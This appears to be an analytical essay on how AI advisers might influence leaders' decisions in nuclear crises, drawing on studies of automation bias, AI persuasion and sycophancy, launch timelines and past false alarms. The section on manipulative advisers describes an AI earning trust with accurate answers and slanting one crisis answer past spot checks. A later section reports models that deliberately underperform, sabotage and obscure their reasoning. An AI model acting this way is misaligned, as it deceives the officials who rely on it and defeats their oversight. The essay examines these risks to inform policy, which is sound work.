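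The experiment also tested only one kind of over-reliance, acting on bad advice. People can fail to act because a machine raised no alarm. A watch officer who depends on a warning system may stop looking at the raw data, and the experiment could not have revealed that. Kahn and colleagues point to an older review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. The mistakes of a very good AI adviser might therefore be the hardest to catch.

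Rejecting a machine's advice can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own mistaken one. Five years earlier, Stanislav Petrov had doubted a machine and been right. Human doubt is therefore not a safeguard in itself, since it helps only when the machine is wrong. Both cases show that people in real military emergencies do sometimes override a machine, as skeptics say, although neither involved a head of government.

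The results are more relevant to people further down the chain of command. Many of the cadets will soon be lieutenants, and some will read sensor displays or check targets with AI assistance. The study is mildly reassuring about that work, because it suggests that people with the right training can resist a machine's mistakes when they can check its output. But an analyst summarizing intercepts often can't, and even a small error rate can produce many errors across thousands of reports.

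Evidence about serving officers is scarcer. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which some military respondents trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and supervise it. Officers may treat a recommendation on the screen differently from how their survey answers suggest. The Anthropic experiment with professional analysts comes closer to staff work. Few of the analysts named the AI as a source, so a leader who received their reports would usually not have known there was machine advice to discount.

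This research moderately supports the skeptics when a leader knows that advice comes from an AI. People with power tend to discount what others tell them, and the professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' study relied on algorithms less than the public did. But discounted advice can still have some influence, and a little may be enough to sway a leader who is close to a decision. The research supports the skeptics much less when the advice reaches the leader through staff, because the staff decide whether to believe the machine.

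Staff could rely on an AI too much even without automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could instruct personnel, through its own procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer could then doubt the AI's output but still follow the rules and pass it up to the leader.

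## Could a more capable or manipulative AI overcome these obstacles?

The skeptical case draws on how leaders treat human advisers and how people treat today's AI tools. A future AI adviser might be more persuasive than any person, or it might pursue its own aims and choose its advice to serve them. Either could happen without the other, since a very persuasive model might argue only for what an aide asked it to, and a model with its own aims might be bad at persuading people. An adviser that combined the two would be the hardest case for the skeptics.

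### What a manipulative adviser would need

A more capable or manipulative AI would first need access to the leader or to the staff who write for him. The staff would be easier to reach, since governments already give their employees AI tools.

The AI would also need a record of being right, because nothing makes people listen to an adviser more reliably than evidence that it is good. A manipulative AI could earn that record honestly, by answering 999 routine questions correctly, and then slant one answer during a crisis. An inspector who rechecked a random 5 percent of its answers would have a 95 percent chance of missing the slanted one.

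Knowing the leader would help too, and users supply much of that knowledge themselves. TechTarget, a business technology publication, gives the example of an executive who reveals the answer he wants by asking a chatbot to "explain why divestment is correct".

Finally, the advice would have to fit what the leader already believes. Presidents seldom give up their view of an enemy because an adviser tells them to, but they can change their minds about how to respond, as Kennedy did within days about how to get the missiles out of Cuba. A manipulative AI would therefore do better to accept a president's belief that the enemy respects only strength, and argue about whether a blockade or an air strike would better show it.

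### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against people unusually good at changing minds. In three of the four experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

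The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in some groups, a lot of preparation. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of them practiced for about eight hours with a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
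|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

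The AI seems to have won by producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

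Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The follow-up does not show how much of the effect would remain after a week, which matters more in a crisis.

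In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, other researchers also found that seven AI models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so an agency's choice of supplier could affect how strongly AI influences its staff.

### How flattery can raise confidence without changing a view

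An AI can also influence people by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users or endorse what they already think. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

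They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical model. Those who got the flattering model trusted it more, rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right, and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected their judgment just as much. This weakens the skeptics' argument that distrust of machines would protect a leader.

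The study had no neutral model for comparison, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. A quarrel with a friend is also very different from a missile crisis. But the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and a leader who overlooked an adversary's point of view could miss a chance to settle.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that flattery can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. In their model, a user states a hypothesis and the AI supplies evidence that fits it. The user mistakes this evidence for a fair sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule. Each new item makes the user more certain but no closer to the truth, because the evidence depends on what the user said and not on what is true.

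A president might think there is a 60 percent chance that an enemy's troop movements are preparation for an attack and a 40 percent chance that they are an exercise. The intelligence files contain plenty of alarming and reassuring reports, and an alarming one is 1.5 times as likely to turn up before an attack as during an exercise. He asks an AI for signs of an attack and gets five alarming reports. If he treats them as a fair, independent sample, his odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to:

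1.5 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 11.4 to 1

That is a probability of about 92 percent. He should have stayed at 60, because the AI could have found five alarming reports whether or not an attack was coming. He thought an attack was more likely than not before he asked, and he still does, but if he had planned to put his bombers in the air only above 80 percent, the flattery has changed his decision.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. A chatbot then gave them further examples.

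| Examples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by an ordinary GPT-5.1 model | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary model did about as much harm as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. More people dropped out of the random-number group, which makes the comparison less exact, and participants had little reason to care about the puzzle. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found similar dangers when people discussed political topics with flattering chatbots, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, though their study had not been peer reviewed, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

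*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that a flattering AI does not necessarily push people further toward what they already favor. The researchers gave 1,500 people a range of economic and social choices, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI. The AI offered 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet on average it moved people away from that leaning, narrowing the gap between people with opposing leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. A more flattering version of the AI narrowed the gap less, but people who used it still did not become more polarized than those who had no AI.

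Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's useful information outweighed its flattery. That could explain why their results differ from those of the number puzzle, where the chatbot gave examples but no counterarguments. A president who talked through a choice with a flattering AI might therefore hear an objection that his staff was afraid to raise.

Even so, the participants who used the AI became more confident that they had chosen well. Some of that confidence was justified, since they also did better on questions with a correct answer. But confidence rose in both studies, whether or not people's judgments improved. For a leader hesitating over an attack, added confidence could matter more than a change of view.

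Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that developers cannot remove sycophancy from military AI through design alone, so armed forces also need to train its users. The Asser Institute, where he works, cites the Dutch army's planned chatbot, DefGPT, as an example of the tools now arriving. Training would probably help analysts more than it would help a president, who may lack the time or desire to do it.

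### Models that mislead their testers

A model can flatter people without having aims of its own, but one that had such aims would also need to hide them from the people who test and supervise it. Developers have begun to report behavior of that kind. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the September release of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly deployed model. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found the model's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, the model deliberately underperformed or carried out sabotage without being detected.

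In much of this testing, OpenAI's researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the results are better evidence of what it can do than of what it would do in ordinary use. Payne's simulated leaders also announced intentions they did not act on, but his game allowed bluffing. Neither case involved a model misleading an official it was supposed to advise.

The findings still weaken one possible safeguard. An agency might hope to catch a manipulative adviser by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers, but that check would be less reliable if the model could control that text.

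People can also make an AI adviser manipulative, even if it has no aims of its own. For example, a foreign intelligence service might tamper with a model that an agency uses. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions it argues for.

### Which obstacles persuasion could remove

A leader's existing beliefs would probably limit a more persuasive AI less than skeptics expect. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who initially disagreed and by 3.7 points among those who initially agreed, though people who already agreed had less room to move. But few participants can have been as committed to their views on a British policy proposal as Reagan was to his opinion of Gorbachev. With a belief held that strongly, an AI would have more success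 if it flattered the leader or argued only about what to do next.

It is harder to see how eloquence could replace personal trust. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. But long use of a flattering AI might make those people less appealing. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They concluded that such AI changes how users approach their closest relationships. The studies covered personal advice and emotional support, and a president's relationship with his secretary of state is different, but he too might come to prefer an adviser who never argues with him.

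Persuasion by an AI would do little once the adversary has made a clear offer through a direct channel. An AI could not have stopped Khrushchev from agreeing to remove his missiles, but it could have persuaded the president's staff that the offer was a trick or that the president should wait before calling.

Bureaucratic friction would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If AI persuades mainly by producing many claims quickly, it loses that advantage when an aide cuts its argument to one line in a briefing paper. The restricted AI in their experiment was still as persuasive as a coached debater, but governments already employ people who argue well. This friction does not protect an analyst who spends an hour questioning the model at the start of the process.

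Powerful people tend to discount advice that contradicts them, and being more articulate might not help an AI much. Flattery avoids this problem because it gives the leader nothing to disagree with. But neither flattery nor eloquence would give an AI the political power of a cabinet member.

### Practiced targets and the people who write for them

Skeptics can reply that these experiments left out most of what protects a leader from manipulation. The participants had no rival adviser to argue the other side and no staff to check the AI's claims, and they gave away a pound at most. A president has spent his career listening to people who want something from him. If the Pentagon brought him a persuasive AI-written case for a strike, the State Department could bring him an equally persuasive one against it. There is also some evidence that knowledge helps people resist persuasion. AI's lead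 over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

This reply is convincing when a leader knows that an AI is trying to persuade him, but less so when the advice looks neutral. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

The skeptics' opponents can also answer that the AI may only have to persuade the few people who draft the president's options, not the president. Imagine that four aides oppose an option and each discusses it separately with the same model. If each independently had a 48 percent chance of coming to support it, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found among opponents, there would be a 93 percent chance that at least one would and only a 5 percent chance that all four would. These figures are far too high for a real White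 House, since expert aides would surely be harder to persuade than paid volunteers. Even so, an AI could probably get an option onto the list, which takes one supporter, more easily than it could get one removed when every aide has to agree. An aide who drafts the list alone would be a much weaker safeguard than a group that has to agree.

The opponents' other answer is that trust could build up over years of routine use before a crisis. An aide who has used a model every day for three years, and has usually found it right, would have more reason to trust it than someone who talks to a chatbot for 14 minutes. The experiments neither confirm nor rule this out. Most of the effect of one conversation had faded within months, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used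 AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than other participants did, so experience may not make people easier to flatter.

Developers replace their models often, so a model with hidden aims that behaved well for a year to win trust might be gone before a crisis came. Its successor might not share its aims. But an aide may think of both as the same product, and so trust the new version because of the old one's work.

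## Does shorter decision time raise or lower an AI's weight?

Officials may have trusted an AI for years before a crisis, but then have only minutes to decide whether it is right this time. Skeptics and their opponents both think short decision times support their case, and both can be right because time pressure has two separate effects.

A president with five minutes to decide can't question an AI or talk to many people, so less time lowers the weight of any adviser he would have to consult. But he also can't check the warning or ask for options beyond those he is given, so his decision depends more on whatever produced the warning and the options. If AI helped produce them, less time raises its weight.

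### From launch to response

Launch on warning shows both effects most clearly. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out a timetable for an American response to a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before he became a nuclear disarmament specialist at Princeton.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes |
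| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs him on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | He gives his order and proves his identity with a code |
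| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has seven of the thirty minutes, and he may spend most of them waiting for radar confirmation. If it comes at minute 15, he has two minutes left to decide with evidence from both satellites and radar. About a dozen senior advisers and commanders should be on the line by then, but Blair notes that some have failed to join in time, in exercises and in real events. Those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

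Other estimates of the president's share range from two minutes to ten. NTI, a nuclear security organization, gives him two or three minutes at best in another version of *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016), a timeline that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies made for it. Blair himself had put the limit at ten, according to The Japan Times (2017). Part of the difference may come from how long US missiles need to escape the attack. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1975 RAND report that they would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If so, he could wait until minute 20 and have ten minutes to decide. Nobody can test these figures properly, since no president has gone through the process during a real missile attack.

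The president also doesn't have to launch. American planners made launch on warning part of the war plans under Carter and Reagan, according to the National Security Archive. But several administrations have had a policy of not relying on it, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Chambers and colleagues think a president would feel strong pressure to launch only if an attack looked massive and likely to succeed, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely.

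### Where AI could save or cost time

AI could save some of the first four minutes, when the warning teams judge whether the satellites have detected an attack. Agahi suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones, or identify a faulty sensor. But even if software finished this as soon as the satellites detected a plume, the president would gain only three minutes. Chambers and colleagues similarly estimate that perfect detection by sensors would add only "seconds or minutes", because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. They suggest giving priority to preventing false alarms.

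The next five minutes are largely spent getting people on the line, and AI would do little to speed that up. A good display might help with the one-minute briefing. In 2019 the Air Force was leading work on a tool to show the president critical information visually. Otherwise, as Chambers and colleagues explain, he would probably get it by voice or video call, without the kind of models that help presidents follow a hurricane. Such a tool could carry weight without recommending anything. The commander has a minute to cover the threat, the options and the expected deaths, so the screen's designer can influence which of these the president notices.

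AI could also take up time. A president who learns that software classified the missile tracks may ask how reliable it is, and a two-minute answer would use more than a quarter of his seven minutes. If nobody tells him about the software, he loses no time but has no reason to ask. Shanahan worries that officials under such pressure could not stop to ask what part AI played in the reports they receive.

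AI might eventually make it easier to add to the list of options. If a model could draft a strike plan in two minutes, the president could ask Strategic Command for a new option even during an attack. But planners and lawyers, who have years to examine the prepared plans, would have no time to examine this one, so an error by the model could end up in the president's order.

### Do hypersonic weapons cut the window to single digits?

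Singer argues that new weapons are already leaving leaders less time to decide. Boost-glide hypersonic weapons go up on a rocket, then glide and steer through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. He accepts that they are not much faster than intercontinental ballistic missiles, but argues that they can steer around sensors and so get much closer before anyone detects them. By his account, leaders traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response, and a hypersonic weapon cuts this to less than 10 minutes.

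The comparison overstates the change. Singer's 15 to 30 minutes include the time the warning teams take, while the president's share is already under 10 minutes on Blair's timetable for ordinary missiles.

Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, also dispute the claim that warning would come late. They simulated a glider based on an American test vehicle and compared it with a ballistic missile launched on the same rocket. The glider arrived sooner than a ballistic missile on the usual high arc, but drag slowed it so much that it arrived later than one on a lower, flatter path. Satellites would detect the launch like any other. The glider would then get hot enough for older American warning satellites to track it for about the first 19 minutes of a typical glide, and newer satellites could probably track it nearly all the way. Tracy and Wright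 conclude that gliders are unlikely to meaningfully reduce the target country's time to respond.

According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021), the director, Michael White, accepted the critics' estimate that a glider would take about 25 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, compared with 30 for a ballistic missile. He thought speed was beside the point because governments want gliders for their ability to maneuver. A glider might fly around the area a radar is searching, and its path reveals little about its target. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, likewise identify beating missile defenses as the main reason governments give for building these weapons.

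Specialists also disagree about the satellites. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American airpower think tank, says China and Russia designed several of their missiles to evade the satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* cites a report that a glider's heat signature fades after the rocket burns out, which makes the glider hard to pick out against the Earth. The Space Force plans more than 90 warning and tracking satellites in low orbit before the end of the decade, partly for this reason. Little about the current satellites' performance is public, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

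Even five minutes could matter a great deal to the president. If every other step in Blair's timetable took as long as before, a 25-minute flight would leave him two minutes instead of seven. (A ballistic missile on a flattened path could leave him even less, so he could face this problem without any hypersonic weapons.)

An invented example shows how a shorter decision time would affect an AI's weight. Suppose the president needs two minutes to consult each adviser, and the warning teams catch 20 percent of the remaining false warnings in each minute of checking. With seven minutes, he can consult three advisers and the teams catch 79 percent of false warnings. With two minutes, he can consult one adviser and they catch 36 percent. An AI consulted in turn with other advisers will probably go unheard. But if an AI produced the warning, the teams are about three times as likely to miss a false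 one, at 64 percent instead of 21.

Gliders could also make it harder for radar to confirm an attack. American procedures require confirmation from two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The Earth's curve hides a low-flying glider from a radar more than a few hundred kilometers away. In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider that starts at 6 kilometers per second slows to half that speed after 6,000 kilometers, and would then cover the last 500 in about three minutes. A radar near the target would detect it too late for launch on warning, although one farther out along its path might detect it as it passed. The president might then have to wait out the attack or trust the satellites alone. If he trusted the satellites, the software that interpreted their data could carry great weight, because no other source could contradict it in time.

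Leaders lose much more time at shorter ranges. Breaking Defense estimates that hypersonic weapons could carry out in 10 to 20 minutes a strike that now takes a bomber or cruise missile two hours or more. Chambers and colleagues worry most about a glider or cruise missile aimed at the leadership in Washington. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from Russian submarines off the American coast to reach their targets undetected. In that case no adviser, human or AI, would carry weight, because the president would have no decision to make before the missiles hit.

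### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at the American warning center in Colorado, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a test scenario into the warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

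On June 3, 1980, screens showed a few missiles, then hundreds, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense and differed between command posts, and once again the sensors had detected nothing. Officers dismissed the alarm within minutes, and technicians later traced it to a faulty computer chip.

One of these alarms may have come within a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles. The aide called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launch. Gates connected this with the 1979 test scenario, but the hour fits the 1980 alarm better.

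Stanislav Petrov had less information in September 1983. Soviet satellites reported one American missile and then four more, and radar could not yet confirm or rule them out. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. After about five minutes he reported a malfunction. Petrov is the main source for this account, and he later said he had thought the chances that the alarm was real were about even. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket plumes.

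The three cases support the skeptics' belief that people can doubt a machine even when they have only minutes to decide. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also cites Petrov as evidence of the value of human judgment. But the American officers didn't have to rely on intuition, because they could ask people who were looking at data directly from the sensors. The Pentagon is planning AI tools that would combine data from different sensors. Such a tool might have caught both American errors immediately, because the sensors had detected nothing. But if the tool itself were wrong and every command post were looking at its output, officers would need to know whom to call for the separate sensor readings, and those people would need to still be watching them.

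Three successes also can't show how reliable human doubt is. If people had only an even chance of recognizing each false alarm, they would still recognize all three one time in eight. Historians can study only warnings that did not end in nuclear war. No real attack has tested whether officers would dismiss a true warning because they have seen so many false ones.

Chambers and colleagues point out that officials correctly identified every past false missile warning before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that the military has since added safeguards. As one check, analysts consider the international situation when they judge a warning. This helps them dismiss a false alarm in a calm month, but it would make the same alarm more convincing in a crisis, as the worked example on priors showed. Petrov's alarm came at a tense time, a few weeks after the Soviet Union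 shot down a Korean airliner, but the United States and the Soviet Union were not fighting each other.

The best-known warning to reach a national leader came in January 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket and officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The officers concluded within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

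### How AI could slow officials down or speed a war up

Officials in longer crises have time to argue about an AI's advice, and an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment suggests that they would. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) asked technology and regional experts to respond to an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people at the table. The AI became "just another voice", and the experts first had to gain confidence in it.

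The organizers found other ways AI could slow a decision. It produces more material for officials to read and authenticate. A fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president might lead Congress to demand action while the White House was still checking whether it was real. The experts also found it harder to tell whether a Chinese move was deliberate once they learned that China had let an AI make some of its decisions.

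This supports the skeptics, but only for advice that people know comes from an AI. The experts asked their questions because someone had introduced the assistant to them. An AI-written paragraph in an agency's report would have raised no such questions and might have saved them some reading. The exercise was also a discussion among experts who were not handling a real blockade, and nobody timed a comparison group working without the assistant.

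Chivvis and Kavanagh also describe how time pressure could raise an AI's weight. If officials think very highly of an AI, even experienced experts may hesitate to contradict it, especially when time is short. One participant compared having the AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

Singer says that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, which is another reason to worry about haste. Kennedy's group had days to discard its most dangerous early ideas. When time is short, this tendency strengthens the case against Singer, because an aide who needs a proposal quickly may get one from a model. The idea everyone locks in on could then have come from an AI, even if nobody consults one in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh note that an AI could also widen the range of options and weaken the pull of the first one, but discussing the extra options takes time.

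SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) argues that AI could also shorten the time for nuclear decisions, even if no government puts it into a nuclear system. Armed forces use AI to find targets and choose responses faster, which could push an adversary to react faster too. Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. For example, American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. A country that loses a radar may get later warning of a missile and have one less way to check that warning.

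SIPRI adds that even officials who fully understand how an AI works may lack the time to assess its output. SIPRI expects the danger to be greatest for states such as Russia and the United States, which can launch some of their weapons within minutes. India and China have typically kept warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows any launch. SIPRI is arguing about what could happen, and does not measure how much AI has shortened decision time in any crisis.

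SIPRI's argument is compatible with the Carnegie findings. Officials in a capital could spend an extra hour trying to understand an AI's forecast while AI helped both sides' armed forces strike more often. Their leader would then have more to read and less time before the next attack.

### Days, hours and minutes

Most well-known nuclear crises have given leaders days or weeks, including Cuba in 1962, Kargil in 1999, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2019 and 2025. In October 1973 American officials had a few hours to answer Brezhnev's letter. The false warnings of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 left minutes. No leader is known to have faced a real nuclear attack with minutes to respond. This is a rough count of famous cases, and a full list of false alarms would be much longer.

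A long crisis can also include moments that leave very little time to decide. Kennedy had nearly two weeks to deal with Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, but he would have had only minutes to respond to a false warning that came on the last morning. Operators of a radar in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, and the air defense command learned that this was wrong only when nothing exploded. The political scientist Scott Sagan recounts in *The Limits of Safety* that the operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

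The skeptics' case is strongest when leaders have days to consult people they trust and staff have a fair chance of catching an AI's mistakes. When leaders have only minutes, the skeptics are right that nobody will stop to consult a chatbot, but AI could still matter a great deal through the warning system and the prepared plans. How much it does so today is unclear, because the public evidence mostly concerns software the Pentagon is developing or planning. The opponents' argument that AI would carry weight in a decision made in minutes is therefore largely a warning about the future.

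AI might carry the most weight when leaders have hours or a few days to decide. Chambers and colleagues think the most likely extreme situation in which a president might consider using nuclear weapons quickly is a regional war in which an adversary has already used them. The president might then feel pressure to respond within that time. He would want to know what the strike had destroyed, why the adversary had ordered it, what forces the adversary had left and how allies were reacting. His staff would have to assemble the answers quickly from many sources, and would have enough time to use AI for much of this work but perhaps not enough to check it. Chambers and colleagues also say most of the people likely to take part in such a decision have had minimal exposure to the process, which would make it harder for them to notice a mistake.
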